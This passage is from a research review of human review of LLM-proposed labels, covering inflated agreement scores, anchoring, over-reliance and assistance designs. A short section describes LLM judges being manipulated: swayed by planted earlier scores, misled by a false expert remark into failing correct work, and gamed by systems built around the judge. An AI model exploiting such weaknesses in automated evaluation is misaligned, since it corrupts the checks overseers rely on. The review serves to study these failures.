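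Even if the independent judge was always right, most of the movement towards GPT-4o might not have been improvement. In 100 pairs labelled from scratch, GPT-4o and the assessor agree on 56, and this example assumes that they are right on all of those. Of the other 44, GPT-4o is right on about 22 and the assessor on about 14, so GPT-4o has 78 correct labels in total and the assessor has 70. If the assessor then sees GPT-4o's labels and switches to them on 16 of the 44, chosen at random, agreement with GPT-4o rises by 16 percentage points, but the assessor's accuracy rises by only about 3.

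The gain would be larger if assessors deferred to the model mainly where they had misread something. This is possible because Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. A proposal of "full support" would prompt them to look again. On these assumptions, the 72% is also closer than the 56% to GPT-4o's real accuracy. But an evaluator could not tell this from the reviewed labels, because deferring to a poor model would also raise its score.

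### The arithmetic of a reviewed score

The effect on a model's score can be written as a short formula. Let $a$ be the share of items on which people who work independently agree with the model. They disagree on the remaining $1-a$. If they see the model's labels first and give way on a share $s$ of those disagreements, the measured agreement is

$$a_{\text{reviewed}} = a + (1-a)\,s$$

In the TREC study, $a$ is 0.56 and the measured agreement under review is 0.72. Solving for $s$ gives (0.72 − 0.56) / 0.44, or about 0.36, so the assessors accepted roughly a third of the model's labels that they would otherwise have disputed. The true share is lower if the reviewed topics were easier.

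The same calculation works for the other experiments:

| Study | Proposals | Agreement without them | Agreement under review | Implied $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | GPT-4o, support for citations | 56% | 72% | 0.36 |
| Berzak and colleagues | Turbo, grammar | 82% | 89% | 0.39 |
| Berzak and colleagues | RBG, grammar | 82% | 88% | 0.32 |
| Schroeder and colleagues | GPT-4, themes | 40% | 81–87% | 0.68–0.78 |

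The figures are not strictly comparable, because the baseline in the grammar study comes from reviews of a person's work, and the last row covers only proposed themes, judged by the majority vote of five workers. Still, trained annotators in two very different tasks deferred to the model about equally often, and crowdworkers did so about twice as often. The crowdworkers also had the most subjective task, so the table does not separate the effect of training from that of the task.

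This could mislead someone choosing between two LLM judges. Suppose judge A matches independent labels on 60% of items and judge B on 70%. The team has A propose the labels and asks people to review them. If $s$ is 0.36, as in the TREC study, A's measured agreement is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.36 = 0.74. A's 74% looks better than B's 70%, although A is ten points worse on independent labels.

B's score would also change if the team measured it against the reviewed labels. Out of 100 items, the reviewers switch about 14 from their own label to A's. If each item has two possible labels and the two judges err independently, B matched the reviewers' own labels on about ten of those 14 and made the same mistake as A on the other four. B would lose ten matches and gain four, so its score would fall to about 64%.

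Having annotators review one parser's output may also raise a rival's score. RBG scored higher against labels made by reviewing Turbo's output than against labels first drafted by a person, probably because the two parsers share some mistakes. Turbo's score rose more, which turned a tie with RBG into a clear lead.

Some recent evaluations leave no way to calculate $a$. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the persuasive tactics of AI agents that had posted covertly in a field experiment. Llama 3.3 70B labelled the agents' comments for cognitive biases. Two annotators, working separately, saw 400 of these labels and marked each one right or wrong. The reference labels were the model's own, reversed wherever an annotator had marked one wrong. Kappa between the model and these reference labels ranged from 0.715 to 1.000, depending on the type of bias. A kappa of 1.000 therefore means only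 that neither annotator marked any of the model's labels for that bias wrong.

Labels can also move toward a model's verdicts after blind labelling. For *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark on language models that invent software components, the researchers labelled 138 responses without seeing the LLM judge's verdicts. They then re-examined every response where they and the judge disagreed, and reported that the judge's verdicts matched 94% of the resulting labels. Since they reopened only the disagreements, agreement could rise but not fall. If they settled half of the disagreements in the judge's favour, the original agreement was 88%.

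Re-examination can correct real mistakes, and the judge may well be good. On a separate question, the researchers labeled 30 of the responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 29. Also publishing the agreement from before the re-examination would let readers see how much of the 94% came from re-examining.

### Scores and rankings

An inflated score matters less if the evaluator only wants to know which system is best. If reviewed labels raised every system's score by five points, their ranking would stay the same.

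Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, provide evidence on this from another part of the same TREC competition. They compared 77 runs, a run being one system's ranked lists of passages for all the topics. The labels record how relevant each passage is to a topic, and the researchers obtained them in four ways:

- An LLM judge called UMBRELA labelled the passages on its own.
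- NIST's assessors labelled them unaided.
- The assessors labelled unaided, but only those passages that UMBRELA had not rated irrelevant.
- The assessors labelled the passages left by the same filter and also saw UMBRELA's label. According to NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track*, the page that distributes the labels, assessors learned for example that UMBRELA had rated a passage "Related" or "Highly Relevant".

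Each run then received an nDCG@20 score. This score counts the relevant passages among the run's first 20, giving more weight to passages that are more relevant or nearer the top. Dividing this weighted total by the total for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1.

To compare the rankings, Upadhyay and colleagues used *Kendall's tau*. It takes every pair of runs and subtracts the share that two sets of labels put in opposite orders from the share they put in the same order. A tau of 0.89 means that the labels disagree about the order of roughly one pair in 18. The table compares rankings from the assessors' labels with rankings from UMBRELA's:

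| How the assessors worked | Tau for single topics | Tau for scores averaged over topics |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.553 | 0.890 |
| Filter only | 0.616 | 0.885 |
| Filter, with UMBRELA's label shown | 0.718 | 0.867 |

When assessors saw UMBRELA's labels, the rankings on single topics were much closer to UMBRELA's, but the overall rankings were no closer. The filter probably accounts for some of the single-topic change, because assessors could not overturn an "irrelevant" label on a passage they never saw. But agreement on single topics rose further when assessors also saw the labels.

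Averaging over topics is a likely reason. One assessor may read a topic strictly and so favour systems that return narrow answers, while the assessor for the next topic does the opposite. These differences lower agreement on single topics but largely cancel out over many. Seeing UMBRELA's label may mainly have removed such differences, which averaging would have removed anyway. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels can replace fully manual ones for comparing runs, and that having people work with the model brings no obvious benefit.

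The study is less informative about whether proposals distort a ranking. Each topic went through only one of the three human procedures, so nobody can compare unaided and reviewed rankings on the same topics. The study also had no second group of unaided assessors, so it is hard to know whether 0.89 is high.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disputed the conclusion using only the unaided and fully automatic labels. They point out that a few very poor systems raise tau for the whole group because they are easy to tell apart from the rest. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, and UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed about the order of 24% of pairs. The system that ranked first under UMBRELA's labels ranked fifth under the assessors' labels. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since assessors had labelled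 only 27 topics unaided. But researchers who announce a better system usually compare it with the best existing ones, and the rankings agreed least among the top systems.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already reported a high overall tau of 0.86 with an older model, GPT-3.5, but still argued against giving up human labels.

Clarke and Dietz also object that a competitor can build the judge into its own system, because a judge that scores passages for relevance can also rank them. A team that included Clarke deliberately submitted a run ordered by an LLM's relevance judgments. It ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the assessors'.

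Clarke and Dietz then simulated a competition in which every system used UMBRELA to sort its results. The systems did improve according to the human labels, but UMBRELA's labels no longer showed which was best. Among the top five systems, they ranked seven of the ten pairs in the opposite order from the assessors' labels. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 on the human ones.

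A similar loop can form when people review a judge's labels. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a post on the University of New Hampshire's computer science site, warns that teams often put reviewers' corrections back into the judge's instructions as examples. The judge then learns from labels it has already influenced.

Overall rankings held up in the TREC study, but a tie became a win in the parser study, perhaps because the program that proposed the labels in the parser study was one of the two being compared. In the TREC study, UMBRELA labelled passages for 77 runs, few of which used anything like it to sort their results, so its influence on the assessors gave most runs no particular advantage. A team is in the same position as the parser study if it uses reviewed labels to compare the model that proposed them with other models, or to compare chatbots when one of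 them runs on that model.

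## Why do reviewers let wrong proposals stand, and does expertise protect them?

*Over-reliance* means following a model's proposal when it is wrong and the person would have done better alone. An example is a physician who knows that ibuprofen interacts with blood-pressure drugs but passes an incorrect reply about it because the model proposed "accept". A crowdworker who has never heard of the interaction may mislabel the same reply with or without a model's help, which is a different kind of mistake.

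Experiments give some support to the ideas that reviewers let wrong proposals stand because correcting them takes effort, and that some reviewers trust the source too much. Reviewers also accept many errors because they lack the relevant knowledge, and expertise should help with those. But experts' labels also move towards a model's proposals, and it is still unclear whether they move less than non-experts' labels.

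### Four candidate causes

*Anchoring* is the tendency for a judgment to shift toward the first value a person sees. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, describe the classic demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw 10 said 25% on average, and those who saw 65 said 45%, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

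Other candidates come from survey research, where one person often checks the codes that another has given to people's answers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, adapted a list of causes from that field to the review of AI proposals. Together with anchoring, the main candidates make these predictions:

| Cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Labels move towards a proposal whoever made it |
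| Saving effort | Reviewers correct less when a correction takes more work |
| Trust in the source | Corrections depend on the proposal's supposed author and on the reviewer's opinion of that author |
| Expecting the system to be consistent | A run of good or bad proposals changes how reviewers treat later ones |

The causes can act together. For example, a reviewer who trusts the model has a reason to save effort. Beck and colleagues could not observe what reviewers assumed about the system, so they did not test the expectation of consistency directly. Instead, they tested the closest thing to it, whether first impressions last.

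### Checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check figures from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and accepted or rejected the proposed figure. (Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from its purchased electricity, and Scope 3 those elsewhere in its supply chain.) The researchers had actually written the proposals themselves, imitating errors that language models make on such tables, so that they could control where the errors fell. Experts had already established the right answers.

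The researchers varied three things at random:

- The first three proposals were either all correct or all wrong.
- Workers who rejected a figure either had to type the right one or could simply move on.
- Half of the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The other seven tables contained four wrong proposals and three correct ones for everybody, and only these counted towards the results. Beck and colleagues separated two kinds of mistake:

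$$\text{undercorrection} = \frac{\text{wrong proposals accepted}}{\text{all wrong proposals}} \qquad \text{overcorrection} = \frac{\text{correct proposals rejected}}{\text{all correct proposals}}$$

A worker who accepts two of the four wrong figures and rejects one of the three correct ones has an undercorrection rate of 50%, an overcorrection rate of 33%, and an accuracy of four out of seven, or 57%.

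Workers who had to type the right figure when they rejected a proposal rejected fewer proposals, as the effort explanation predicts. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. The effect on accuracy is less certain. In the 2025 preprint, a simple comparison found slightly higher accuracy with typing than without it (68% against 66%), but a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics found no difference. The abstract of the published version (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026, *Harvard Data Science Review*) reports fewer corrections and more accepted errors but makes no claim about accuracy. There is therefore no good evidence that the extra work made the labels worse overall. Where it matters most to catch errors, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag wrong proposals and another supply the corrections.

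Workers whose first three proposed figures were wrong were hardly more suspicious afterwards than those whose first three were correct. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers quickly form a lasting view of a system, although people with firm opinions about AI may need more than three tables to change their minds. The bonus did not help either, perhaps because it was too small or too hard to win, or because the workers were already doing their best.

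Workers' opinions about AI did correlate with their performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more of the errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct figures. The workers who had not taken the survey, who are closest to the people an evaluator would normally recruit, behaved like the AI-friendly half of those who had. Opinions can't be assigned at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference.

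The sceptics' higher accuracy is also partly due to the mix of proposals. Four of the seven proposed figures were wrong, so a worker who rejected everything would score 57% and one who accepted everything would score 43%. Suppose a sceptic accepts 30% of wrong proposals and rejects 30% of correct ones, while a more trusting reviewer accepts 40% of the wrong ones and rejects 20% of the correct ones. On Beck and colleagues' seven tables, the sceptic would be right 70% of the time and the trusting reviewer 69%. But most evaluators would not use a model that was wrong so often. If nine proposals in ten were correct, the sceptic would still be right 70% of the time, but the trusting reviewer would be right 78%. Sceptical reviewers are useful for finding a model's errors, but they would not always produce the better set of labels.

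### Errors that reviewers cannot recognise

Workers caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although every screen had a summary of the rules at the bottom.

That 31% may reflect workers' trouble understanding the table rather than deference to the AI. One of the correct proposals was just as demanding, because workers had to know that companies can calculate the emissions of purchased electricity in two ways. Only 21% handled it correctly, so most workers rejected a figure that was right, which misunderstanding could explain but deference could not. Workers also spent about as long on wrong proposals as on correct ones (54 seconds against 55), which would make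 sense if many of them didn't notice anything wrong.

The experiment used only ten tables, so each of these percentages rests on very few examples. As Beck and colleagues acknowledge, it also had no group that worked without proposals. Without one, we cannot tell whether reviewers who missed an error would have found the right figure alone, so the experiment does not measure over-reliance in the strict sense.

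Non-experts can check a proposal against what is on the screen, but they are much less dependable when the check requires a concept they have not learned. Beck concludes in a doctoral dissertation that having non-experts check a language model's labels can greatly reduce the need for domain experts, even in a highly specialised task. That seems plausible if most of the model's mistakes can be seen without specialist knowledge. For example, a crowdworker could reasonably check a medical answer for misspelt drug names, but not for omitted drug interactions.

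### Teachers and a grade of five out of ten

A lack of knowledge cannot explain the results of an experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers, because the researchers gave them nearly everything they needed to find the right grade. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) showed each teacher a student's exercise with five answers and a checklist that marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The exercise came with a grade of 5 out of 10, and teachers then entered the grade they thought it deserved.

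The grade was always wrong. For half of the teachers, the student had four correct answers and deserved 8, so the 5 was harsh. For the other half, the student had one correct answer and deserved 2, so the 5 was lenient. Within each half, some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade and others that an algorithmic grading system had. The outcome was the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one:

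$$\text{gap} = |\text{teacher's grade} - \text{fair grade}|$$

A teacher who left the 5 alone would have a gap of 3.

| Proposed grade | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was harsh, the AI label left a gap 22% larger than the colleague's label did, after adjusting for teachers' subject, region, experience and usual leniency. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. When the grade was lenient, the label made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence of no effect because the interval is wide and includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

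All the teachers saw a 5, so the comparison measures the effect of adding the word "AI" to a proposed grade, not anchoring itself. Without a group that didn't see a 5, it is impossible to say how much of the average gaps of 1.4 to 1.9 the 5 caused. The gaps look like strong anchoring, since the fair grade was easy to work out from the checklist, but some teachers may have had other reasons to depart from the checklist. In their comments, several mentioned taking a student's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account.

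Goulas and colleagues explain the harsh result mainly by trust. In their account, teachers who thought the algorithm capable and responsible let its low grade stand. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Teachers rated the algorithm only after entering their own grade, so they may have chosen the ratings partly to justify that grade. They also considered the algorithm less capable than a human colleague, for harsh and lenient grades alike, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because of its ability. A simpler possibility is that teachers find a strict machine more believable than a generous one.

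The AI label had its clearest effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues caution that the differences between these groups are uncertain, but the result for teachers confident with technology fits what Beck and colleagues found about people who like AI. Beck and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may overlook more of an automated system's errors because they tend to view AI favourably, which would be a concern when developers review labels for their own models. However, neither experiment tested AI researchers.

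### Experts who see a model's topics

Researchers can tell whether a proposal influences experts only if some experts work without one. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *The LLM Effect*, with four specialists in international policy and proposals from GPT-4. The experts read transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India and marked which of 20 topics each paragraph discussed. Two experts labelled each of four transcripts, one with GPT-4's labels on the screen and one without.

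On every transcript, the expert who saw GPT-4's labels agreed with them more than the expert who did not, with kappa between 0.09 and 0.48 higher. Three of the four experts also worked more than twice as fast on average with the labels as without them (Choi and colleagues left out the fourth, who had been interrupted). An expert working that quickly is probably checking the labels more than reading the text afresh, as the effort explanation would predict.

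In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with six analysts and 12 school improvement plans. In one condition, they added a written warning that a model's suggestions can anchor people's judgment and told the analysts to treat the suggestions sceptically.

The previous section estimated how often reviewers give way where they would otherwise have disagreed with the model. The same calculation works for these studies, and it works for kappa as well as for percentage agreement as long as chance agreement stays the same:

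| Reviewers | Agreement without proposals | Agreement with proposals | Share of disagreements given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' experts | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Akter and colleagues' analysts | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| The same analysts, with a warning | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The specialists let wrong proposals stand at least as often as the trained annotators in the grammar and citation studies, and less often than the crowdworkers who labelled quotes about the pandemic. The tasks and measures differ too much to rank the groups, and ten people is a small sample for any estimate. The warning made almost no difference.

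The analysts in Akter and colleagues' study worked no faster with the model's labels (71 words a minute) than without them (74), but their labels still moved closer to the model's. Saving effort is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. They reached 90 words a minute in the condition with the warning, but that condition always came last, when they had the most practice. Practice with the list of topics may also have brought their labels closer to the model's.

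A proposal can also narrow what experts look for. Before labelling, Choi and colleagues had their specialists draw up the list of topics from other interviews. The two who worked alone arrived at 27 topics between them. The two who started with GPT-4's list of 22 ended up with 12, and spent most of their effort merging or deleting the model's topics instead of finding new ones. When all four compared their topics, they settled on 20, five of which GPT-4 had missed. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping even though it took up little of the interviews. Similarly, a physician evaluating a medical answer might check the three errors a model has flagged without looking for others.

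### When the model explains itself

An explanation might help reviewers notice when a proposal is wrong, but it can also make the proposal more persuasive. In a study reported in *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), 20 participants, nearly all graduate students, wrote instructions for GPT-4o to rate the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. They looked at the model's labels, revised their instructions at least four times, and then labelled 50 tweets by their own judgment. Eight of them had also read the model's reasons for its labels.

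Those eight agreed with one another more in their final labels than the other 12 did (average kappa 0.33 versus 0.19). The task was to teach the model each person's own view of the tweets, so their higher agreement suggests that the model influenced people's views instead. Only two of the eight ended with instructions that matched their own labels better than their first attempt had, compared with seven of the other 12. With so few people, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

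Another result suggests that reading the explanations brought people closer to GPT-4o. When the model followed participants' first instructions, it matched the final labels of the eight who read explanations more often than those of the 12 who did not (59% against 51%). The researchers attribute this difference to chance, because participants wrote those instructions before anyone had read an explanation. But participants wrote their final labels at the end of the session, after the eight had read the explanations. The same difference would appear if the explanations had shifted those eight people's judgment towards the model's. The groups were not fully random, though, because two people assigned to see explanations turned them off, and the researchers counted them among the 12.

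### What is known about experts

Experts move towards a model's proposals, as policy specialists and education analysts did in small experiments and NIST's trained assessors did in a much larger comparison. The teachers' results show that professionals may leave part of an error in place even when the right answer is easy to work out, and that labelling the source as an AI can make this worse.

Moving towards the model's answer can make reviewers more accurate. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, medical teachers sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking they require, such as remembering or evaluating. The teachers tended to follow suggestions from a model that was 95% accurate, and their own accuracy rose. A reviewer who resisted every suggestion from a model that accurate would do worse than one who accepted them all.

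Expertise can protect a dataset from wrong proposals without making the experts themselves any harder to sway. Suppose a model mislabels 100 items. Crowdworkers get 40 of them right when they work alone and 20 when they see the model's label. Experts get 85 right alone and 65 with the label. Both groups get 20 fewer items right when they see the label, but the experts' labels are far better in both conditions.

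The studies above suggest that knowledge helps people recognise errors. They provide little evidence on whether it makes people less influenced by a proposal, because none of them gave experts and crowdworkers the same items, with and without proposals, and checked the results against a trustworthy answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* left open whether domain experts would anchor less than its crowdworkers and confidently overrule the model when they should. Fort and Sagot's grammar study gives a small reason to doubt that they would, because the more accurate of its two annotators was the one who let a weak program's obvious mistakes through.

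None of these experiments involved physicians reviewing an LLM judge's verdicts on medical answers, or in-house staff reviewing labels for their own product. An organisation that relies on such reviewers can test them on a small scale. It can slip some proposals it knows to be wrong into the experts' queue, have other experts label the same items without proposals, and compare the two groups' accuracy on those items.

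### A second model as reviewer

Language models used as judges are also swayed by earlier verdicts, so replacing human reviewers with them may not solve the problem. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt included a note that the text was a revision, along with a score for the earlier version. The researchers had picked that score at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed.

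The same happened when GPT-4.1 re-examined the categories of 222 marketing messages that an older model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of them without seeing the earlier label and 11.3% when the prompt included it. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier verdicts prevented the loss of accuracy in a related test on other messages, but did not stop its numerical scores from falling.

A judge can also be misled when it has tools to check the facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two AI judges that inspected the same transfer of data between databases and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had also read a false remark, supposedly from an expert, and still marked the work as a failure. Newer models may be harder to mislead than GPT-4.1, but Kapetanovic and colleagues consider it the most direct safeguard to leave the earlier verdict out of the prompt. A second model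 that hasn't seen the first one's verdict can give an independent opinion, although it may still make the same mistakes.

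## Which kinds of AI assistance make labels more accurate or faster?

Most experiments so far have shown people a model's verdict and asked them to keep or change it. Models can also help by labelling the items they are confident about and leaving the rest to people, by finding evidence without giving a verdict, or by filling in the tedious parts of a form. In one large experiment, having the model label the confident items and having it find evidence both made labels more accurate, though evidence stopped helping once the raters had practised. Time savings are usually modest and depend on whether the model takes over slow work, such as searching, or just gives people more to read.

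### Sending people the uncertain items

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared several kinds of help with fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict became the reference label.

The researchers also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to do the same job. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, quotes evidence word for word, explains whether the evidence supports each claim, and gives an overall verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of crowdworkers who could also search the web (an appendix gives 84.7% for the crowdworkers).

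The AI did much worse on sentences where it was unsure. To measure its confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, dropped the badly formatted answers, and calculated the share of the remaining verdicts that matched the most common one. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowd 71.3%. Using the crowd's labels for those sentences and the AI's for the rest was 89.3% accurate, better than either alone.

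If a share $q$ of the items goes to people, the combined accuracy is

$$A = (1-q)\,a + q\,h$$

Here $a$ is the AI's accuracy on the items it keeps and $h$ is people's accuracy on the items they receive. With $q$ at 280/1,918, or about 0.15, and $h$ at 0.713, $a$ works out to about 0.92. The crowd can raise total accuracy even though it is less accurate than the AI overall, because it only has to be more accurate than the AI on the sentences it receives.

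The gain is about 30 sentences, and it may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure it. Routing also doesn't catch mistakes the AI makes confidently. No person would check the 1,638 sentences the AI kept, and the AI was wrong on about 125 of them.

Routing can also save money. Beck, Kemeter and Dürrbeck (2025), in *Towards Integrating ChatGPT into Satellite Image Annotation Workflows*, compared 15 human and automated annotators, including ChatGPT, with a domain expert on classifying land use. In a simulation, sending people only the images with low certainty scores cut costs by more than half with little loss of quality. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, describes the scores as the model's own estimates of its uncertainty. Routing fails if a model's mistakes get certainty scores as high as its correct labels,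 so an evaluator should check that the scores track accuracy.

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested a similar filter. Professional translators reviewed errors that a GPT-4-based error detector had marked in 13 sets of translations from English into German. The detector found no errors in 24% of the segments, and the translators added none to nearly nine in ten of those. Giving full marks to every segment in that 24%, without human review, would have changed the order of only one pair of translation systems. But the translators could see that the detector had found nothing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than unaided labels would have been.

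### Evidence without a verdict

For the 280 uncertain sentences, the DeepMind researchers tested which parts of the AI's output help people most. They split a pool of crowdworkers into ten groups, with about 72 people in each. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the output. The table gives the average accuracy of individual workers in five of the groups:

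| What workers saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasons and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

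(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.)

Only quoted evidence clearly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasons and verdict helped more when they were right but greatly reduced accuracy when they were wrong. Unassisted workers did better on the same sentences, so this was over-reliance in the strict sense. Showing a verdict with a confidence score but no reasons also did harm. A verdict alone seemed to do some harm, but that difference could be due to chance.

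A more accurate model would make its verdicts safer to show, but it would also make the human check less useful. If the rates in the table stayed the same, showing the verdict would produce more accurate labels than showing only the evidence once the AI was right on more than about 74% of the items. Above about 76%, accepting the AI's label without a human check would be more accurate than asking one person with either display. Showing the verdict would therefore be the best choice only between about 74% and 76%, though the rates would probably change on easier items.

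The AI's mistakes misled workers despite warnings and a bonus for accuracy. Everyone who saw the AI's output read several warnings that it could be misleading. In a further experiment, workers could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their labels were correct. Those who saw the AI's verdict and reasons still did worse than unassisted workers when the AI was wrong.

Every kind of help slowed workers down, including the evidence that made them more accurate. They took longest with search results alone, perhaps because they read through the results looking for an answer.

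### When raters have practised

The researchers then collected more votes per sentence from workers who saw the evidence. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual workers were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Combining these majority labels with the AI's labels for the other sentences was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when the crowd had no help.

Practice may explain much of that two-point gain. The 89.3% came from the first round, while the later round was open to people who had already taken part. In a third round, with an average of 471 people per group, unassisted workers from the same pool were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, nearly as often as the earlier workers who saw evidence.

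Evidence made no detectable difference in this third wave. Combined accuracy was 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it. The fullest display, which showed evidence, reasons, a verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Workers were still more accurate than the AI on those sentences, so it remained worthwhile to route them to workers.

Evidence may therefore be most useful to people new to a task, who might not know what to search for. It would be risky to assume that it helps domain experts as much, since none took part as assisted raters. The balance also depends on the model, and much stronger models have replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro. An evaluator would have to repeat the comparison after changing the raters or the model.

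### Which work the model takes over

Unlike fact-checkers, experts who fill in databases spend much of their time finding and entering details. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the Global Terrorism Database, which experts compile from news reports. For each attack, the experts read a set of articles and fill in nine fields, such as the country, the target, the weapon and the number of people killed. In a test with 212 sets of articles, seeing a language model's proposed entries reduced the experts' time by 25%.

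The experts adopted about 60% of the proposals. They used the proposed country 92% of the time but the proposed location only 40%. Gu and colleagues point out that "location" can mean anything from a broad region to a specific site. Experts who had not seen the proposals made entries that matched more than 55% of them, so the experts who did see them would probably have chosen most of the adopted entries themselves.

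This is good evidence that the proposals save time, but not that they improve the labels. Experts agreed with each other more when they could see the proposals, but anchoring would also raise agreement. The models also tended to invent values. When the articles gave no information for a field, most of the models that Gu and colleagues tested correctly identified this only about a quarter of the time. An invented casualty count looks like a real one, so an expert has to return to the articles to catch it, which uses up some of the time saved.

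In *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, Wang, Stevens and colleagues at Meta (2024) found that AI assistance sped up one task and slowed down another. In the first, 46 annotators classified 1,187 comments on social media posts. Half of the annotators used a form with answers preselected by a model, along with its confidence. They took 12% less time, saving about three seconds per comment, and their accuracy was nearly the same (96.5% against 96.3%).

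In the second task, 20 annotators wrote answers to questions about images, and half could ask a model for a draft. Those with drafts took 23% longer. The drafts were often several paragraphs long, and annotators had to read and check them. Wang and colleagues had also told them not to copy the text. The answers written with drafts were 39% longer but only slightly more helpful on average, and some repeated details that the model had made up. The annotators were using such a tool for the first time, so they might have become faster with practice.

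| Study | What the model supplied | Change in time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Entries for nine fields about an attack | −25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Preselected answers about a comment | −12% |
| Zouhar and colleagues | Marked errors in a translation | −10% |
| Wang and colleagues | A draft of a written answer | +23% |
| DeepMind researchers | Search results, evidence or verdicts for a fact-check | longer |

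Zouhar and colleagues also report that the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, a much larger drop than the one from 58 to 52 seconds per segment. The drop is larger because the assisted translations ended up with more than three times as many marked errors, most of which the system had supplied, so it is a real gain only if those extra marks are correct.

Assistance saves time when

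$$t_{\text{check}} + w\,t_{\text{fix}} < t_{\text{produce}}$$

where $w$ is the share of proposals that need correcting and the three times are those for checking a proposal, fixing a wrong one and producing a label from scratch. Suppose an expert needs 60 seconds to find a casualty figure in several articles, 15 seconds to check a proposed figure against the right passage, and another 60 seconds to replace a wrong one. The proposals save time unless more than 75% of them are wrong. For a yes-or-no question that takes five seconds to answer, four to check and five to correct, they save time only if fewer than 20% are wrong.

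The earlier findings about speed mostly fit this pattern. Correcting grammatical tags was much faster than entering a tag for every word. The crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, since they still had to read each quote and also had to consider a list of themes. When the form itself highlighted those themes, they were no faster than people without suggestions, so entering the labels was probably not what took most of the time.

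A large time saving can mean that reviewers have started to read less, as the policy specialists probably did when they worked more than twice as fast with GPT-4's labels.

### Sparing the experts

Even when assistance saves no time overall, it can shift work from experts to people who are easier to find. Beck, Steinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting*, did this with greenhouse gas figures from 139 company reports:

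1. GPT-4 extracted the figures.
2. Two non-experts, drawn from a team of seven, separately checked each report and corrected the figures. They had received training in two meetings, with a practice round in between.
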